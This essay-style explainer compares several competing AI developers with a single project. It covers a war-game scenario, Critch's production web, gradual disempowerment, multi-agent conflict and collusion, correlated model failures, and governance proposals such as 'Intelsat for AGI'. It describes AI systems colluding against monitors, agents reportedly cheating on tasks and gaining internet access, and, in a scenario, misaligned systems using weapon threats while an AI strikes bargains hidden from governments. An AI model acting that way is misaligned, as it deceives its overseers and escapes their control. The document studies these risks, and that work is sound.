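In the January scenario, sabotage leads to a settlement. An Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn of a nuclear response if the United States continues. The United States retaliates against Iran but doesn't escalate further, and within weeks the powers agree to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, said this felt "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", although similar things often happen in the project's war games.

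### Decisions move from people to AI systems

People could lose control to AI systems even if no developer comes to dominate, no war breaks out and no single system rebels. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described how this could happen in *What multipolar failure looks like* (2021). In his main example, companies start using AI tools that recommend business decisions. The tools work so well that managers let them run whole departments, and eventually some replace chief executives. Companies that keep people in charge are slower and lose business.

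The automated companies increasingly trade with one another. Some mine materials, others supply electricity or construct buildings, and new factories use robots to make almost anything. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, a chain of production that needs nothing from people outside it. By the time people are sure that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

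This outcome can occur even if no company wants it. Suppose human approval of every deal adds 5% to a company's costs in an industry with a 4% profit margin. If the company matches its automated rivals' prices, it loses money. It can drop the human check or go out of business, and either way the check disappears. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it reaches the same result no matter who carries out each step, so replacing one reckless chief executive would change very little.

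*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, extends the argument beyond companies to economies, states and cultures. These have served people partly because they needed human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. People also have some direct control through voting and shopping, but much of their influence comes from being hard to replace.

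AI could weaken all of these ties at once. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy, educated or content, much as some oil-rich governments can neglect their people. Losing influence in one area can also make it harder for people to resist losing it in another. For example, if AI companies earn most of the money, they can pay for lobbying and for AI-generated media that make further automation seem natural.

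In the most important reply to Critch's post, Paul Christiano argued that AI systems that were really aligned with the people they worked for would not let this happen to them. A company's AI manager would warn the shareholders that the business was heading for disaster and would act in their interests. On this view, the production web is mainly a story about misaligned AI, and solving alignment would prevent most of the harm.

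The reply is convincing when one owner can avoid the danger alone, but weaker when each owner faces a prisoner's dilemma. An honest AI manager might say that everyone would be better off if all companies slowed down, but that its own company would go bankrupt if it slowed down alone. Aligned systems could help owners negotiate a common rule better than they could today, but somebody would still have to agree to the rule and enforce it.

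Alignment could keep owners in control while everyone else loses most of their influence. For example, an AI manager that serves its shareholders perfectly has no duty to a former employee who owns no shares.

### When AI systems deal with one another

AI systems that work for different developers can also fail in their dealings with each other. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide these failures into three kinds:

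- **Miscoordination:** systems with the same goal fail to cooperate. Two self-driving cars may both want to let an ambulance through, but block it because one has learned to pull left and the other right.
- **Conflict:** systems with different goals fail to cooperate, for example when two military systems each respond to the other's preparations.
- **Collusion:** systems cooperate when people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

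Better alignment would not necessarily prevent conflict. As Hammond and colleagues point out, AI systems can be aligned with different people whose interests clash. In theory, such systems should still be able to find a deal that is better for all sides than fighting, but they may lack enough information about each other to find it.

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, and fighting would cost each of them 10. A believes there is a 70% chance that B is weak and a 30% chance that B is strong. A weak B would win a fight 30% of the time, so it will accept an offer of 20 (30 − 10). A strong B would win 60% of the time, so it will accept nothing below 50 (60 − 10).

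If A offers 50, B always accepts and A keeps 50. If A offers 20, a weak B accepts and A keeps 80, while a strong B fights and A expects 30 (40 − 10). The lower offer is worth

0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65,

so A makes it, even though this brings a 30% chance of a fight. A is doing exactly what its owner would want. A strong B would like to prove its strength, but if that strength comes from a secret flaw in A's software, A will fix the flaw as soon as B reveals it.

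Threats can cause a similar failure. When two systems are dividing 100 units, one that can commit to never accepting less than 60 may get a better deal, because its rival must then choose between 40 and a fight. If both commit at the same time, their demands total 120 and cannot both be met.

stefan.torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that developers can't safely leave this problem to their AI systems. Developers are better placed to solve it in advance, perhaps because they don't yet know whose system will have the stronger position. They could build separate systems that are compatible, for example by agreeing on how the systems will settle disputes, or they could build one joint system. The post considers a joint system better for the world, but thinks developers have at least weak reasons to prefer separate ones.

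Successful bargaining between AI systems could also be bad for people. In the January scenario, two misaligned systems threaten to use conventional and biological weapons. The American system, which is aligned, agrees to let them have three-quarters of space if they leave Earth alone. Humanity survives, but most governments never learn about the bargain their AI systems made.

Collusion between AI systems is a particular problem for developers that use one system to monitor another. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), groups of AI agents at OpenAI worked together to cheat on tasks and gain internet access in the summer of 2026. But these agents came from one company, so the episode doesn't show that rivals' systems would cooperate as readily.

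### Wages, population and a late singleton

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers what life might be like if power remained divided after advanced AI arrived. If a machine can do a job for 50 cents an hour, no employer has much reason to pay a person more. Some people might still earn money because customers preferred a human priest or performer, but most wages could fall below the cost of living. Bostrom compares workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s, after cars and tractors had replaced them.

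People could still become rich from what they owned. If machines did all the work, almost all income would go to the owners of machines, land and other capital, and total income might be enormous. Even a small investment could then support someone comfortably. People with no savings would depend on charity or the state, and Kulveit and his co-authors give reasons to doubt that a state would remain generous to citizens it didn't need.

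Population growth could eventually use up the new wealth. Human populations grow slowly, but the owner of a digital worker can copy it in minutes. If a digital worker earns $3,000 a year and costs $1,000 to run, owners can profit by making more copies until competition between the copies pushes earnings down to about $1,000. If the workers are conscious, a vast number of minds could be living at subsistence level.

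Bostrom also doubts that a multipolar world would stay multipolar. A later breakthrough could give one power the decisive strategic advantage that nobody gained the first time, or the powers could create a singleton by treaty to avoid wars and wasteful competition, especially if new technology made promises easier to enforce. The January scenario ends in the second way, with the three AI systems designing a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce their agreement. By the end of 2028, it is running on most of the world's AI chips.

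### Early signs of each path

| Path | Early sign | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One developer pulls away | Followers fall further behind, measured in doublings of capability and counting unreleased models | Released models are close, and outsiders can't compare the unreleased ones |
| Merger or state control | A leading developer hands its computers or model weights to a rival or a government | The US government favours some suppliers but doesn't run them |
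| Regulated rivalry | A leader delays a valuable model because a binding rule requires it | A voluntary accord sets no limit on speed |
| Sabotage | Governments announce red lines, and projects suffer unexplained damage | Experts openly discuss strikes |
| Decisions move to AI systems | Companies and governments can't overrule their AI systems without halting their own work | Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code |

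Talk of attacking data centres is already public. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) reported in September that an American expert had proposed military strikes on Chinese data centres to prevent a breakthrough in superintelligence. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres built abroad may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm their rivals. But one expert's proposal is much weaker evidence than a government's warning about what it would attack and why.

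The gradual path may be the hardest to notice because each step looks like an ordinary business decision. It would be more useful to track how often people reject an AI system's recommendations, and whether the company can withstand the consequences when they do, than to track how much of the work AI does. A company can automate nearly everything and still be able to change course.

Some signs fit more than one path. For example, a government might place staff inside an AI company to enforce safety rules or to prepare to take the company over. If the staff can only inspect the company's work, regulated rivalry is more likely. If they also decide which models the company trains and who may use them, the state has already begun to take control.

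## Are several developers safer than one?

Several developers are probably safer than one if the main danger is that a small group uses AI to seize power, but a single developer is probably safer if the main danger is an accident, provided that it uses its freedom from competition to be careful. Nobody has measured either danger, so any overall comparison rests on judgement. The answer also depends heavily on whether the other developers could contain a disaster caused by one of them, and on who would control a single project.

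### The case for several developers

A coup has always needed many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep working, so they can stop a would-be dictator by refusing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them, build hidden loyalties into systems that other people rely on, or keep the most powerful capabilities for themselves.

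All of this is easier without rivals. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a lone project has no competitive reason to sell its best models, so its leaders can keep them private, and fewer outside experts could then discover a secret loyalty. A single project would also get more of the president's attention, so it would probably work more closely with the government, and the two could become a single centre of power.

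Several developers offer less protection if they all operate under the same government. A president who could take over one company might be able to take over five, so competition protects better against an ambitious chief executive than against an ambitious head of state. Having more developers also means having more leaders who might try to seize power. The case for several developers therefore depends on rivals being strong enough and willing to resist such an attempt.

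Rivals can also find one another's errors, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models in 2025. If companies build their models differently, one company's AI may detect a problem that another's missed.

A third benefit is that having several developers can preserve a variety of values. A lone developer's decisions about how its AI discusses religion or politics would affect everyone who used advanced AI. With several developers, people who disliked one developer's decisions could use another's AI. But this preserves variety only if the developers differ. Five companies that hire from the same city, train on the same internet text and sell to the same businesses may build models that express similar values.

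### Do rival models make the same mistakes?

Today's models are less independent than the number of companies implies. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

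If five programs each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, at least three would fail at once only 0.9% of the time. If the improvement over a single program were less than half as large, a majority would still fail more than 5.4% of the time.

The same paper reports that models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge tends to favour models that resemble it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that similar AI systems may be ineffective at overseeing one another. These are serious problems for any plan that relies on one company's AI to catch another's faults.

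Some of the evidence that different developers' models make the same mistakes is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Overlapping training data and similar training methods may be partly responsible. But even forecasters who work alone tend to be wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. If two people gave every question a 50% chance, their errors would have a correlation of exactly 1. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that how alike models seem depends on how an analyst defines independence and which models and questions the analyst includes.

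### The case for one developer

A lone developer can stop for tests without falling behind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a joint project would let today's rivals decide together how to divide their resources between safety and speed.

Forethought expects a smaller benefit. Teams inside one project can also race each other, and regulation could reduce racing between separate companies. Companies also sometimes compete to look safer than their rivals, which a single project would not need to do.

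Merging American projects could ease or intensify the race with China. Suppose the United States leads by six months and gains another three by pooling its computing power. If China responds by merging its own projects and gains four, the American lead shrinks to five months. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause, even with a longer lead.

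Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a healthy lead, so that it could "cash in" part of that lead for safety work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that this plan assumes China would not start a war to prevent American superintelligence, and that the American government would care enough about safety to use the lead for it.

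Security is another argument for a single project. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that as of 2024 no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels. A company at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the best state hackers. A government project could impose much stricter controls on its staff and buildings.

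If five companies each had an independent 10% chance of losing their model weights to spies, the chance that at least one did would be 41%. A single project would be safer unless its own risk exceeded 41%, which is possible because a national project would be an obvious target for serious attacks. Forethought also thinks the government could protect several projects, or require them to protect themselves, which would make a merger less necessary.

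With a single project, inspectors would have only one organisation to understand, but they couldn't compare it with others. Today, if a company says a safeguard is impractical, an inspector can check whether a rival already uses it. In a government project, the inspectors and the developers might also answer to the same official.

Finally, fewer developers mean fewer chances for somebody to make a terrible decision. Suppose five developers each judge whether a dangerous system is safe to release, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one will release it. This is called the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious party decides the outcome for everyone.

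### Proposals for a single project

In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The government's Genesis Mission, by contrast, is a programme of research that uses AI for science. More than 15 federal agencies will contribute to it, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

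Calls for government control also come from the left. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the government to nationalise the AI companies, which he considers deeply dangerous and increasingly embedded in the national security system. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both government control and ownership, and argues that people make similar demands during every major technological revolution. Nationalisation would not necessarily create a single project, though, because a government could own several AI companies and let them keep competing.

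Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. He ranks it against a private project and a purely national one.

| | Private | National | US and allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids provoking a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owners to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
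| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project ranks first on five of the seven criteria and last on feasibility. These ranks summarise Belfield's arguments, not measurements, and he offers those arguments as a contribution to an unsettled debate. He calls a national project "a significant concentration of power" and argues that an allied one would be harder to misuse because several governments would share the decisions. His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies and which became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

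Some people support a well-designed single project because they think the industry will end up with one anyway, as training costs rise and companies have to earn them back. Rising costs reduce the number of developers the market can support, but not necessarily to one. If customers spend R in total, each developer must spend C, and all of them share the market equally, there is room for about R/C developers. With total revenue of $500 billion and costs of $150 billion each, at most three could survive. Forethought adds that antitrust law works against a monopoly, and that a government can be closely involved in AI through contracts without merging the companies.

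### Five developers with a 5% risk each

Suppose five developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that harms everyone. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%.

With a single developer, the total would be 5%. But merging the Western projects would still leave foreign ones. If four of the five developers merged and the fifth was Chinese, two would remain, and the total would be 9.8%.

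The answer changes if the failures share a cause. All five might rely on the same training method, for example, and it might have a flaw that nobody has noticed. If half of each developer's risk came from such a flaw, there would be a 2.5% chance that all five failed together, and each would have a further 2.6% chance of failing for its own reasons. The total would then be

1 − 0.975 × 0.974⁵ = 14.4%, or slightly less with unrounded figures than the rounded ones suggest.

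If all the risk were shared, the chance that at least one of five developers fails would be 5%, the same as for a single developer. Similarity between developers therefore lowers that chance, as long as each developer's own risk stays the same. But it also makes it less likely that any developer will be able to help if another fails.

This matters if rivals can contain a failure, for example by repairing the software that an escaped AI system is attacking. The table assumes they can contain only failures with separate causes, since a shared flaw would affect them too.

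| Share of separate failures that rivals contain | All failures separate | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 14.4% |
| 80% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 95% | 1.2% | 3.1% |

Five developers with separate failures are safer than one only if they contain about 80% of those failures. With two developers, containing about half would be enough. Having similar models is an advantage when nobody can contain failures, but a disadvantage when containment works well.

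A lone developer might also reduce its own risk, since without rivals it could spend longer on safety. If its risk fell from 5% to 2%, five developers would have to contain 92% of their failures to match it. But a lone developer can also become complacent. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a careless central project might do more damage to national security than the present arrangement. If the lone developer's risk rose to 10%, five rivals would need to contain only 58% of their failures.

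### What the dispute turns on

Containment depends on whether attack or defence is easier, which probably differs between dangers. Several companies could work together to repair software faster than a rogue AI system found flaws in it. They could do much less about an engineered virus that was already spreading. They would also have to learn of the failure in time, which is harder if it involves a model its developer has kept secret.

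Whether several developers are safer than one also depends on how difficult alignment is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new superintelligent system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. In a large population of systems, about a tenth would then share them. They think people would have a better chance with this population than with a single system, partly because a weak party can gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

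But it matters how many allies people would need. The table shows the chance of having enough among five systems if each one's alignment is independent of the others'.

| Chance that each system is aligned | One system | Five, one ally is enough | Five, a majority is needed | Five, all must be aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.999% | 99.1% | 59% |

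Five AI systems are always better than one if a single friendly system can protect everyone, and always worse if a single hostile system can destroy everyone. If the majority wins, five are better when alignment is easy and much worse when it is hard. If all five developers use the same alignment method, so that it works for all of them or for none, having five makes no difference. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that people could become casualties of a long conflict between AI systems. If such conflicts were likely enough, relying on one system might be safer.

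Whether the people running a single project can be trusted can matter more than all of this. Suppose a lone developer has a 2% risk of an accident, while five developers contain 80% of their failures and so have a total accident risk of 4.9%. If having five developers also brings a 2% chance that someone uses AI to seize power permanently, their combined risk is 6.8%. The lone developer is then safer only if the chance that its leaders, or the officials above them, seize power is below about 5%. This comparison treats dictatorship and catastrophe as equally bad. Someone who considers extinction much worse would accept a higher chance of dictatorship to avoid it.

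Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It stresses that it is very uncertain, and that its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, at under 10%, is lower than many other people's. A reader who puts that risk at 50% could accept most of the reasoning and still prefer one project. Forethought also thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

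If several developers could reliably follow a common rule, they would get much of the benefit of a monopoly and still be able to check one another. In Gan's model, such a rule removes most of the danger of a race without reducing the number of developers. The case for merging them is therefore strongest if they cannot keep an agreement. But a merger also requires an agreement, and companies or countries that can't agree on how fast to develop AI may find it even harder to run a company together.

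### A joint project with divided control

Several proposals try to combine the safety of one project with some of the checks that rivals provide. The most detailed is "Intelsat for AGI", from Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It is named after Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The proposed project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and its member countries would ban all other frontier training on their territory.

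The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States alone, or any four founding members together, could therefore block a major decision.

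The voting rules might let the United States pass the two-thirds test alone. It would hold 52% of the shares, the other founding members would share 15%, and countries in good standing would get 10%. Further countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would have no vote. If companies bought all of it and only the countries' shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. Only the separate vote of the founding members would then restrain it.

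The plan also has physical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founding member could shut all of them down. The project would encrypt its models and divide the key, so that unlocking a model would require six of the nine founding members.

The main objection is that the strongest member might take over. Somebody has to unlock a model to use it, and half of the computers would be on American soil. A shared off switch would discourage a takeover, but Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes that the United States might well refuse one. It suggests a milder version in which each country can destroy only its own chips, so the other members could not shut down the American half.

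The note's author has also become more hesitant about the idea since writing it. He now thinks it more likely that AI's improvement of its own software will have fairly small effects, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Either would make a monopoly less necessary. Intelsat is an encouraging precedent for countries building something together, but less so for keeping it exclusive. It faced more and more competitors from the 1970s onwards and became a private company in 2001, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*.

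### A global project

A project that included China could end the race between states as well as between companies. But according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, it would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation and, if it succeeded, could become very powerful relative to any member country. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned one. If so, a global project would need a constitution fit for a government, and its members would have to agree on it before they knew how much power they were handing over.

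### A public core with private sellers

A central project could also do only part of the work. In one design that Forethought mentions, it would carry out the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. This would avoid a race to train the largest model while still giving the public a choice of suppliers.

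The weakness is that the project would decide how close the models it shared were to its best ones. A company with competitors has to sell good models to survive, but a monopoly shares them only because of a policy that its leaders could change. The private companies could complain, but they would have no frontier model of their own to use instead.

### A few licensed developers

The least drastic option is to keep several developers and require each to get permission before a major step. Belfield describes how this could develop from existing rules. Companies would first have to notify the government of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually get approval in advance, as they already do for rocket launches. Governments could deny advanced chips to a company that refused.

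A licence could also limit any developer's lead. Forethought suggests making the leader sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, rivals could stay within about a year of the leader by buying these weights. This would make a decisive advantage less likely, but each sale would also create another copy that could be stolen.

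The main objection to licensing is that it moves the concentration of power to the office that grants the licences. A president who controlled that office could reward loyal companies and shut out the others. Established developers could also press for requirements that no newcomer could afford. Published criteria and appeals to independent courts would make both abuses harder, although a two-year court case would be little help to a company whose rivals released new models every few weeks.
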